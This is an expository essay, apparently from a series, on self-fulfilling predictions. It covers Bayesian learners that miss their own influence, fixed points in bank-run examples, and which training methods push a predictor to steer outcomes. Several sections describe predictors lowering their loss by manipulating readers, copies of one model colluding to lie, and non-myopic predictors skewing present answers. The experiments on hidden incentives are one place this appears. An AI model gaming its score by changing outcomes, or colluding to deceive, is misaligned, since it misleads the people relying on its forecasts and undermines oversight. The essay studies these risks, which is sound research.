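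Two predictors can't both gain from colluding, because their payments add up to zero, but they don't lose anything by it either. If both say that the loan gives a 20 per cent chance, the regulator does nothing and each receives zero, as if both had been honest. Either could profit by breaking the agreement, which is supposed to prevent collusion. That incentive may be too weak for predictors that also have another goal, such as getting easier questions next month, and that can rely on each other to keep lying.

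Using two copies of one model is the obvious way to equalise their knowledge, but it makes this kind of reliance easier. If a copy expects the other to give the same answer as it does, it expects a reward of zero for every answer, so the reward gives it no incentive even to be accurate. Hudson's training avoided this by treating the other copy's answer as fixed while adjusting the model. A more capable model might still work out that the other copy reasons exactly as it does.

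## What a passive Bayesian learner cannot learn about its own influence

An expert who knows the reaction function f can work out how each possible forecast would affect the outcome. Most forecasters don't know f and have to learn from what happens after they publish. A passive learner assumes that its outputs don't affect its data, so it doesn't try to learn f. Bayesian learning provably succeeds under very general conditions, but some of those conditions fail when the data depend on the forecasts, and the remaining guarantees are weaker than they look.

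### What Bayes' rule guarantees

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out two results about Bayesian learners. One is that a learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, provided that the data come from one of its hypotheses and that this hypothesis started with a weight above zero. Researchers call this condition realizability.

The other result needs no assumption about where the data come from. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the learner's total logarithmic loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than −log w. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability that hypothesis gives. If w is 1 in 1,024, the learner's extra loss is at most 6.93 in total, the same as the loss from ten forecasts of 50 per cent.

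Both results cover only the hypotheses on the learner's list, so a longer list gives more protection. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose list covers everything that a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives his bound on its errors. Let μ be the true source of the data and M the learner, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. Then

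Σₜ E[ Σₓ (M(x | past) − μ(x | past))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

The outer sum runs over all time steps, the inner sum runs over the possible next outcomes x, and E averages over the pasts that μ might produce. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is less than 693 plus the constant. With two possible outcomes, a forecast that is off by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 for each outcome, or 0.02 in total. Ignoring the constant, the learner therefore makes at most about 35,000 such errors on average, even if it runs for ever.

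The bound applies to any computable source. This excludes most sources that look up M's forecast before producing an outcome, because no program can compute M.

### When the source consults the predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained in 1963 why no program can calculate a predictor this general. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for all inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones as follows.

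1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far.
2. Add whichever digit it gave a probability of 50 per cent or less.
3. Repeat.

The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor gives at most 50 per cent to every digit that appears, so it loses at least 0.69 on each digit and never converges to the right forecasts. A program that generated the sequence would predict it perfectly. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

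This source's reaction function jumps from f(p) = 1 when p is at most 0.5 to f(p) = 0 when p is higher. It is an extreme version of the school that assigns tutors by a threshold, and it also has no fixed point. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

Solomonoff's predictor avoids the argument only because no computer can run it. A sequence built to contradict its forecasts would not be computable either, so the bound would not cover it. Sterkenburg points out that this is little help in practice, because a computer can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, and anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the calculation. A computable rule for stopping turns the approximation into a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies.

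The argument relies on the jump at 50 per cent. In the bank-run example f is continuous, so correct forecasts exist. A Bayesian learner may well find one, and it can do so without learning anything about its own influence.

### A newspaper that assumes a constant rate

Suppose a newspaper covers a series of similar banks, one at a time, and uses a passive learner to forecast runs. All of the learner's hypotheses give every bank the same chance of a run, whatever the newspaper prints, and differ only in what that chance is. A common starting point is a Beta prior, which works like an imaginary record of past cases. With a record of one bank that had a run and one that didn't, all rates between 0 and 100 per cent are equally likely at first.

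After r runs in n cases, counting the imaginary ones, the learner's average estimate of the rate is m = r/n. The newspaper publishes this number. Let y be 1 if the next bank suffers a run and 0 if it doesn't. The new estimate is

(r + y)/(n + 1) = m + (y − m)/(n + 1).

Under the learner's own model, the average value of y is m, so the expected change in the estimate is zero. But depositors read the forecast, so the true average is f(m) and the expected change is

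(f(m) − m)/(n + 1).

For the earlier bank-run function, the drift f(m) − m equals −1.5(m − 0.1)(m − 0.6)(m − 0.9). It moves the estimate towards the stable fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9, and away from 0.6.

Mathematicians study this process as an urn to which someone keeps adding black or white balls, where the chance of adding a black one depends on the share of black balls already there. As Franchini (2025) explains in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, the share settles at a fixed point with probability 1 if f is continuous. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) shows that this limit is a stable fixed point, and that every stable fixed point has some chance of being the limit. The newspaper will therefore end up forecasting either 10 or 90 per cent, and both outcomes are possible.

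Early luck largely determines which forecast a newspaper settles on, so two newspapers with the same software and the same kind of depositors could settle on opposite ones. The first forecast is 50 per cent. There is a 32 per cent chance that the first two banks both suffer runs, which raises the forecast to 75 per cent, and a 38 per cent chance that neither does, which lowers it to 25. The forecast tends to rise from 75 per cent and fall from 25. Later surprises can still carry it across 60 per cent, but their effect shrinks as banks accumulate, and the thousandth bank moves the forecast by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

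If the first two banks have no runs, the average path reaches 11 per cent after about 1,100 cases. A newspaper whose early cases are split more evenly between runs and no runs takes far longer, because each new case changes the average less as the record grows. The table shows the average path from a record of 100 cases, half of them runs.

| Cases in the record | Published forecast | Range that the learner considers 95% likely to contain the constant rate | True chance of a run after this forecast |
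|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 40–60% | 47.6% |
| 1,900 | 40% | 37.8–42.2% | 35.5% |
| 13,600 | 30% | 29.2–30.8% | 24.6% |
| 101,000 | 20% | 19.8–20.2% | 15.8% |
| 447,000 | 15% | 14.9–15.1% | 12.5% |

The learner grows steadily more certain of its current estimate, although from the second row on the true chance is outside its range. An analyst who compared recent banks with earlier ones would see that runs were becoming rarer. She might then replace the constant rate with one that changes over time, but that model would still leave out the effect of the forecast. The earlier newspaper published the latest share of runs as its next forecast, which fell from 50 to 12 per cent in ten rounds because the newspaper discarded its old data.

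Once the forecast has settled at 10 per cent, the learner is well calibrated, and a constant rate explains the runs it observes. After 10,000 cases, it can practically rule out any rate above 12 per cent. But its model is still false, because it implies that one bank in ten would suffer a run even if the newspaper printed 90 per cent, when nine in ten would.

### What the record leaves out

The bound on logarithmic loss holds for this newspaper, but it doesn't reveal the mistake, because it compares forecasters on the data that occurred rather than the data each would have produced. Suppose the newspaper has settled at 90 per cent. On the newspaper's record, a rival that always forecast 10 per cent would have an average loss of 2.08, compared with the newspaper's 0.33, so Bayes' rule gives the rival almost no weight. But if the newspaper had printed 10 per cent from the start, only about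 one bank in ten would have suffered a run, and the rival's loss would also have been 0.33.

A learner could do better if its hypotheses allowed the chance of a run to depend on the forecast. It could then learn from the drift in its own forecasts, since a record like the one in the table shows how depositors reacted to forecasts of 50, 40 and 30 per cent. Franchini shows how to reconstruct the function f from such a path, but only at the values the path visited. Once the forecast has stopped moving, new data give information about f only at that value.

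To learn about other values, the newspaper would have to print forecasts that it doesn't believe. Suppose it has settled at 10 per cent and now prints 5 per cent for some banks and 15 per cent for others, chosen at random. Runs then occur at 8.5 per cent of the first group and 12.5 per cent of the second. The newspaper would need about 480 banks in each group for this difference to be twice its standard error. Even then it would know only how f behaves near 10 per cent. To find the other stable forecast, at 90 per cent, it would have to print forecasts above 60 per cent, and most of those banks would suffer runs. Choosing a forecast for the information it will produce is a way of acting on the world, and here depositors would bear the losses.

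#### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists have studied the same problem in games. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) analyses equilibria in which each player does as well as she can given her beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen if she played differently. Since she never does, nothing she sees contradicts them.

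Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast this with a policymaker who adopts a new policy because of a false belief about its effects. When the policy doesn't work as expected, the policymaker gets evidence against the belief. A self-confirming belief leads to behaviour that produces no such evidence, so players may never escape a bad equilibrium unless they experiment enough with other actions.

Economists have also studied forecasters whose predictions affect the prices they predict. Thomas Sargent and Albert Marcet showed in 1989 that whether such forecasters' estimates converge depends on the stability of a differential equation, just as the sign of f(m) − m determines where the newspaper's forecast settles. If the estimates converge, they reach a rational expectations equilibrium, where forecasts are right given that people act on them. This can happen without anyone learning what effects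 other forecasts would have had.

Even a learner with the right hypotheses can fail to learn its own influence. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider decision makers such as an advertiser whose sales are α + βx plus random noise, where x is its advertising spending. The advertiser knows this formula but not α or β. It updates its estimates by Bayes' rule and always chooses the spending that looks best for the current period. New data make its estimate of β more precise only to the extent that its spending differs from its past average. As the estimates settle, so does the spending, and the advertiser can no longer tell whether it has popular products and weak advertisements or the reverse. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such a decision maker fails to learn the true values with probability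 1 for almost every α and β.

Their theorem excludes rules that hold a predicted outcome at a target, and Kaji and colleagues note that complete learning can be likely under such rules. Suppose, for example, that f(x) = α + βx and that a newspaper with current estimates a and b always prints x = a/(1 − b), the forecast that would be correct if those estimates were true. This rule holds the expected gap between outcome and forecast at zero.

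#### Variation without a hypothesis to explain it

Varying the forecasts doesn't help a learner if none of its hypotheses let the outcome depend on the forecast. Suppose the newspaper prints a 10 per cent chance of a run for a random half of the banks and 90 per cent for the rest. Half of the banks suffer runs, and the constant-rate learner becomes sure that the rate is 50 per cent. The newspaper's files show a large difference in run rates between the two groups, but every hypothesis the learner considers implies that the difference is a coincidence. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, make the general point that an agent with a wrong model can hold false beliefs that depend on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

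A predictor that publishes samples instead of probabilities, as a language model does when it writes text, varies its output automatically. Suppose a predictor announces "A" or "B" at random, using its current probabilities. When it announces A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B happens otherwise. When it announces B, B always happens. Anyone who compared outcomes after the two announcements would soon see that they almost always match what was announced. But this predictor assumes that A happens at a constant rate, so it only counts how often A happens.

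If the predictor announces A with probability p, A happens with probability f(p) = 0.99p. The only fixed point is zero, so in the long run the predictor will almost always announce B, and B will happen. The predictor therefore drifts to the more reliably self-fulfilling of its two announcements, although nothing in its method favours self-fulfilling forecasts.

In this case, p falls very slowly. The drift is −0.01p, so p shrinks on average in proportion to n^(−0.01), and the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ for p to halve. A predictor that started at 50 per cent would still announce A about 44 per cent of the time after a million rounds, averaged over many repetitions. Over any realistic period, the example behaves almost like Pólya's urn, the case f(p) = p, in which every value is a fixed point and chance alone determines the limit. If all rates were equally likely at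 the start, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Treating one's own output as evidence

The constant-rate learner ignores its own forecasts. A model can make the opposite mistake and treat its outputs as evidence about facts they cannot reveal. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model must then choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. In the recordings, the expert found the prize every time he or she opened box 1. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize, when the true chance is still one half.

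Let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

- **as evidence:** P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- **as an intervention:** P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) means that the action was set from outside the system that the model describes. The factor P(a | θ) is how likely the expert would have been to take this action given θ. The second formula omits this factor because the model selected the action without access to θ, so the choice carries no information about θ, although its result still does.

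Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The expert used the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The best machine paid out on 75 per cent of tries and the others on 25 per cent. Suppose the model first tries machine 3, which pays nothing. If the model counts its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent despite the failure. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8 per cent.

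In two of the three runs where the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine. In one of these, it used machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid only five times and machine 1 was the best. In all three runs with interventions, the model used the best machine at least eight times in the last ten rounds. Three runs of each kind are too few to show how often the error occurs, but the formulas show why it occurs.

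A language model can make the same error in a conversation if it reads its own earlier reply as though an informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on data that includes its own text would also confirm its biases. They expect little harm when the other data are informative enough to reveal the hidden facts.

Choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice. In the bank example, the newspaper learns nothing about how sound the bank already was by printing a forecast, but the forecast affects what depositors will do next. Treating the forecast as an intervention keeps the newspaper from concluding that the bank is unsound just because it said so. The newspaper must still learn f from the forecasts it has tried.

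### Putting the predictor inside its own model

Some researchers have tried to repair passive learning by including the system's own outputs in the history it predicts, so that its hypotheses can describe how outputs and observations affect each other. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct version, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the combined sequence of an agent's actions and observations. For a predictor, the actions would be its forecasts.

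A passive Bayesian learner can fail to learn its own influence even in a world that only repeats each of its actions back to it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action, although every earlier one has. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no program could generate the sequences that cause the failure. They don't know whether the agent's own decisions would ever produce such a sequence.

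Rescaling the prior's probabilities for the next observation so that they add up to one removes this failure. They can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. With the rescaling, the agent learns any deterministic world from which it keeps receiving observations, even if an adversary chooses its actions. Whether it also learns worlds that involve chance is an open question, so the result doesn't cover depositors who react unpredictably.

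#### Reflective oracles

In Wyeth and Hutter's model, the agent's behaviour takes more computing power than any of its hypotheses has, so none of them correctly describes its own actions. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, can solve this problem. An oracle here is an imaginary device from the theory of computation that answers questions no program can, not a question-answering AI. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability above 50 per cent.

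Demski and Garrabrant explain that the oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a paradox. A source like Putnam's asks the oracle whether the predictor gives more than a 50 per cent probability that the next symbol is a 1, then produces a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the source produces a 1 half the time, and a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. Having Holmes and Moriarty choose their stations at random is the same kind of solution.

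A learner with a reflective oracle can include processes that contain the learner itself among its hypotheses, so the ordinary convergence theorem applies again. Wyeth uses this to design an agent that learns to predict its own actions. The theorem covers only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes. To show that the agent also learns the effects of other actions, Wyeth assumes that interference with its decisions always gives each action some fixed chance of happening. This interference provides the variation that the settled newspaper lacks.

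Without that variation, an agent's doubts about itself can last. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. It is not certain that it would choose to swim once in the water, so it never jumps in and never finds out. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent that mostly trusts itself would act almost optimally, but he has since said that the theorem is broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take.

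Reflective oracles don't determine which fixed point a forecaster will reach. If the source follows the bank-run function, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all consistent, and different reflective oracles can give different answers. Wyeth suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves would need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but he has not studied this. Demski and Garrabrant also object that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter note that a computer can approximate at least one such oracle ever more closely, but that doesn't make the agent practical to run.

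#### Agents that predict themselves and each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for several agents that learn about one another. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent. With reflective oracles, these hypotheses can include every computable universe as well as the one the agents actually inhabit, so the agents' predictions converge to the truth even though the other agents keep changing as they learn.

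These agents treat their own actions as evidence about the rest of the world, which Ortega and colleagues' rule forbids. The rule assumes that an agent's choice is independent of the hidden facts, but this is false if other agents run the same program. For example, if two newspapers use copies of one model, what one is about to print is good evidence of what the other will print. If depositors read both, a newspaper that ignored this evidence would misjudge their reaction.

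Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs about the universe and itself. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong. A newspaper built this way might know that its forecasts influence depositors and correctly predict what it will print next. It could still keep printing 90 per cent because it has never seen how depositors would react to a forecast of 10 per cent.

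## Which training methods lead a predictor to use its influence

Whether a predictor uses its influence depends partly on how its developers train it. It can model how depositors react to its forecasts without using that information. But if developers keep whichever version scores best, they can end up with a predictor that steers depositors even though it has no information about them.

The earlier derivative of the expected quadratic score has two terms:

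2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the current true probability. The second is the gain from shifting that probability towards the outcome the forecast favours. A training method that follows only the first term stops at a fixed point, while one that follows both moves towards a forecast that maximises the score.

The simpler of the earlier bank examples, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p, shows the difference. Its fixed point is 12.5 per cent, and the forecast that maximises the score is zero. Suppose the predictor is a single adjustable number, p, which a newspaper prints for every bank of a certain kind.

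### Old records and repeated retraining

The developers might train the predictor on records from before the newspaper published any forecasts. Five per cent of the banks in those records suffered runs, so p settles at 5 per cent. Each bank's outcome was already fixed when the predictor made its guess, so no guess could improve its score by affecting the outcome. Such training is consequence-invariant, meaning that it never favours a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. As before, the 5 per cent forecast is wrong once the newspaper prints it.

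If the developers collect new data after each release and fit the predictor again, its forecasts climb from 5 per cent towards 12.5. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this kind of retraining converges. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
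- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the quadratic score, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition is that this slope is below 1. In the simple bank example the slope is 0.6, and each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance. The bank-run function with three fixed points is too steep near 0.6 to meet the condition, which is why its result depended on the first forecast.

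Retraining can also fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome always contradicts the prediction, as with Putnam's sequence, so the retrained predictions keep alternating between 1 and 0. In another, the loss is linear instead of curved, and the predictions jump between their two extremes no matter how weak their influence is.

This procedure does not select forecasts for their effects, because the developers fit each model to data they already have and discover how the model has changed the data only after releasing it.

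### Gradient descent on live data

Developers seldom retrain large models from scratch. They use gradient descent, which adjusts the model by a small step after each outcome or batch of outcomes. If y is 1 for a run and 0 for no run, the step under the quadratic rule is proportional to y − p. The calculation treats y as a fixed number, even though the forecast p helped cause it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after the instruction in machine learning software that treats a quantity as constant.

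Averaged over many banks, the step is proportional to f(p) − p, which is the first term of the formula without the second. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that small steps of this average kind converge to a fixed point from anywhere close enough to it, provided that the slope of f there is below 1. (They are the Johannes and Rubi of the earlier post about share prices.)

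Suppose the newspaper starts at 50 per cent and each outcome moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1. On average the forecast falls to 17 per cent after 50 banks and 13 per cent after 100, then stays near 12.5 per cent. Now suppose the developers add the second term but keep the same predictor, depositors, scoring rule and step size. The first step is identical, because 2p − 1 is zero at 50 per cent, but the forecast then falls past 12.5 per cent and reaches zero on the 26th step.

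According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, researchers have proved that training converges to a stable model whether developers release an update after every data point or in batches. These proofs assume a well-behaved loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Without that assumption, researchers have proved only that training reaches a model that retraining on its own data would barely change. Most experiments in the field combine real datasets with invented reactions, because real people may take years to respond to a new model.

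### Selection and reward

Selection, by contrast, can favour a copy whose forecasts lower its penalty by changing what happens. Suppose the developers run 20 copies of the predictor, each for its own group of similar banks. Each copy always prints the same probability of a run, from 0 per cent for the first copy to 95 per cent for the last, in steps of 5. The copies closest to the fixed point print 10 and 15 per cent and have average penalties of 0.098 and 0.12. The copy that prints zero has an average penalty of only 0.05, because its readers are calmer and its banks have fewer runs. The developers keep that copy, although nobody has calculated f or intended to calm the depositors.

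Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, gives the same result if the reward is the forecast's score after publication. A policy-gradient method tries different forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each forecast's average score and chooses the forecast with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson point out that both methods train the predictor towards the score-maximising forecast. They add that an ordinary gradient learner can acquire the same tendency if developers choose its settings, such as step size, by comparing total scores over long live runs.

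| Training method | What it treats as fixed | Forecast for the simple bank | Forecast for the bank with three fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting old records | Outcomes from before publication | 5% | The rate before publication |
| Repeated retraining | The latest batch of data | 12.5% | 10% or 90%, depending on the start |
| Online gradient descent | Each outcome, once it has occurred | 12.5% | 10% or 90%, depending on the start and on chance |
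| Selection from a wide range of forecasts | Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Nothing | 0% | 100%, or about 3% if it starts low and explores little |

What a method treats as fixed matters more than whether it uses gradients. Developers could estimate a gradient by printing 12 per cent for some banks and 13 per cent for others and comparing the scores. The lower forecast would score better, so they would keep reducing p until it reached zero.

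The same distinction applies to side channels inside the computer. Suppose a setting of a model happens to disturb the machine's memory, so that the machine records a falsely low loss. Trial and error would keep and refine that setting. Ordinary gradient training calculates its steps from the intended formula, which has no term for the fault, so it is as likely to lose the setting as to keep it.

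Many researchers want to include the second term. Kehrenberg and colleagues say the score-maximising model is usually more desirable because it has the lowest loss after release, and they survey methods for finding it. One method releases a variety of models, uses the results to estimate how people react, and calculates which model would do best. This is a sensible way to reduce a company's prediction errors, but it also deliberately steers people, because it chooses a model partly for how it will change them. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer procedures that hold the outcome's probability fixed while choosing the forecast. The resulting forecasts are honest, and which fixed point they reach depends on accidents such as the starting value.

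### An argument that its author withdrew

One argument in the online AI safety debate held that even plain predictive training would produce something like an agent. A powerful predictor whose forecasts affect the world has to output a fixed point to be accurate. A complicated world will have many fixed points, some easier to predict than others. Training reduces the loss, so it should produce a predictor that picks the easiest one, even if the outcome is very bad for people.

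Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, answered with a procedure much like gradient descent. It starts with a guess, simulates a million outcomes the guess would lead to, and moves the guess 1 per cent of the way towards what those outcomes imply. After thousands of repetitions it reaches a fixed point, but in her example another fixed point had a better expected score.

In a variant of the bank run, f(p) = p − (p − 0.05)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.7), so the fixed points are 5, 40 and 70 per cent. Training moves a predictor that starts at 50 per cent up to 70, where its average penalty is 0.21. At 5 per cent the penalty would be less than 0.05. But to get there, the predictor would first have to give forecasts between 50 and 40 per cent, which are too low for the outcomes they produce, and each step of training corrects such errors.

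The author then withdrew the argument and gave a further reason. Suppose a model that writes out its predictions produces story A 70 per cent of the time and story B 30 per cent of the time, and the world follows whichever story it produces. The new data are then also 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. If B is easier to predict, the model will predict the details of B better, but training on these data will not make it produce B more often.

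The argument still holds for selection and for reinforcement learning on outcomes, where a version that happens to produce B more often scores better and so leaves more copies or receives more reward. Gradient training also favours some fixed points over others. A model may start out more likely to predict stories that are simple for it to represent. Its forecasts can also drift towards whichever story comes true more reliably, as in the earlier example where announcing B always worked and announcing A failed once in a hundred times.

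### Experiments on hidden incentives

In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether changing only the training method could make a learner exploit its influence. Their learners were tiny, with one or two adjustable numbers in the basic tests, so the experiments are best seen as early demonstrations of a mechanism.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers each round. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would not be random in the next round. The learner could therefore accept a larger error in one round to make the next one easier.

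The other test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect every time.

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the step size. This added selection to the existing training without changing the measure of performance. With large populations, the learners often failed, giving deliberately bad predictions in the first test and cooperating in the second. They failed more often when the intervals were shorter.

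Selection over longer periods explains some of the failures, but the learners also failed when replacement happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit when selection happens. Selection would then favour cooperators even though it takes no account of later rounds.

Q-learning showed a similar problem without any population. The researchers set it to ignore future rewards, yet in three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so most of the rewards it received were 0, for cooperating after cooperating, or −½, for defecting after defecting. Its estimates for the two moves stayed close together, although defecting always gave a higher reward in the current round.

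#### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", which rotates learners among several copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, a rival gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours that learner. In the two small tests, context swapping reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

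It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove away some types of reader sooner. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The readers' reactions were built into the simulation, so the result is about how selection amplifies such reactions, not how real readers behave.

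Context swapping also needs separate copies of the environment that don't affect one another. A news website could divide its readers into groups, although readers in different groups may talk to each other. But a forecaster of a national election has only one electorate.

#### Training on users' reactions

Some developers now train language models directly on how people react to them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that uses the "Love" reactions users can give to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The researchers trained one model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive this reaction. They used its predictions as part of the reward for training a chatbot, alongside separate models that judged helpfulness and safety. The model sometimes predicted a low chance of a "Love" reaction for replies that rightly refused a request, because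 users seldom respond warmly to a refusal.

This reward openly favours replies for their effect on the reader. The hidden incentive in Krueger's sense would be to change users so that later replies please them more easily. A reward model fitted once to past reactions can't reflect such a change. But if a company repeatedly refitted the model to new reactions and kept whichever chatbot received the most, it would recreate the conditions of the 2020 tests with real people. To test for this, researchers would have to follow the same users over several rounds of retraining and check whether their tastes changed more than a comparison group's.

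### What historical data leave open

Pretraining on old text doesn't reward influence, but it also doesn't determine what a model will do once people act on its answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that many rules fit a historical record equally well, because the record contains no case in which the predictor's answer affected the outcome.

In the simple bank example, a predictor could learn at least three such rules. It could report what will happen after it publishes (12.5 per cent), what would happen if it said nothing (5 per cent), or the forecast that will score best (0 per cent). All three rules give 5 per cent on the old records, so no amount of those records can show which one the predictor has learned.

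Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect a predictor to report its probabilities honestly instead of maximising its score. Both rules require it to estimate probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation that never improved its answers during training. If training tends to find the simpler rule, it will tend to find the honest one. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the honest rule is simpler for a neural network. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a model can pursue a different objective on new questions even if training set the right incentives on the old ones.

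An honest predictor could still have several correct answers available, as in the bank run with three fixed points. It has no preference among them, so something else about its design must determine which one it gives. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a deliberate choice, but they note that a system may still have to search through possible outcomes to find any fixed point.

### What myopia would settle

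Many non-myopic rules, which look beyond the score of the present forecast, also fit historical data perfectly. One is to maximise total accuracy over all the questions the predictor will ever answer, which would favour a rapid stream of easy questions. Another is to minimise total error, which would be lowest if nobody asked the predictor anything again. Either rule could lead the predictor to give a worse answer now to change which questions it gets later.

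Myopia would remove that motive. It would also rule out a predictor that behaves well for a long time to gain something later. Rubi and Johannes think myopia is a plausible result of ordinary training when forecasts don't affect which questions people ask next, but they know of no way to guarantee or check for it.

Myopia doesn't stop a predictor from influencing the event it is forecasting now. The expert who announces a zero chance of a bank run is perfectly myopic, because her gain comes from that forecast. In the table above, reinforcement learning reaches zero without giving any weight to later rounds.

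Developers also can't be sure that training for myopia will produce it, as the Q-learning runs showed. Rubi and Johannes describe a subtler possibility, in which a capable system that will answer many similar questions might infer that if it skews this forecast to help its later ones, the instances of itself answering other questions will probably do the same for it. It could then expect cooperation to improve its score on the present question, even though that score is its only objective. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces systems that consider only the effects of their own answer, but historical data can't distinguish the two kinds of system, because both give the same answers on that data.

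### Whether the predictor must model itself

Some researchers have hoped to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by building predictors without self-awareness. A learning program has no special access to its own workings, and it processes data about itself like any other data. On this view, a predictor might model a machine that makes forecasts without ever connecting that machine to the forecast it is about to make.

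Critics replied that a large model that learns to describe its own forecasting would store much the same information twice, once to make forecasts and once to describe them. Training that favours simple models would tend to merge the two copies. Part of this disagreement was about training methods. Those who expected no self-fulfilling forecasts were imagining a model trained on a fixed set of past cases, while their opponents were imagining one whose loss depended on what happened after it made a forecast.

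The discussion used the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional machine from a story by Abram Demski. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a later post in the exchange, describes several ways the machine could reach a fixed point without recognising itself. In the simplest, its operators ask a question, the answer becomes part of the news, and they ask again. Each new answer reflects people's reactions to the previous one, until the answers stop changing. The constant-rate newspaper settled at 10 or 90 per cent with even less self-reference, because its forecasts didn't take readers' reactions into account at all.

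Another way requires only that a predictor believe some other predictor is always right. Suppose predictor A is forecasting the economy and expects a finance minister to consult predictor B. A drafts an account of the coming year in which B forecasts a recession, the minister reacts, and no recession follows. But A believes that B is never wrong, so it revises B's forecast in the draft, which changes the minister's reaction, and so on. A keeps only drafts in which B's forecast comes true. The post's author later conceded that this need not always happen, since fixing one inconsistency can create another, but a self-consistent account would still be among the most plausible.

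A predictor can therefore reach a self-fulfilling forecast without a model of itself. Such a model matters more for whether the predictor can reach the forecast in one step or choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. Demski suggested that a good enough predictor might foresee the whole sequence of questions, answers and reactions, and give the final answer immediately. If it wrote out its forecast in enough detail, its operators could read the sequence and decide whether to go through with it.

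## Outputs chosen for their effect on human readers

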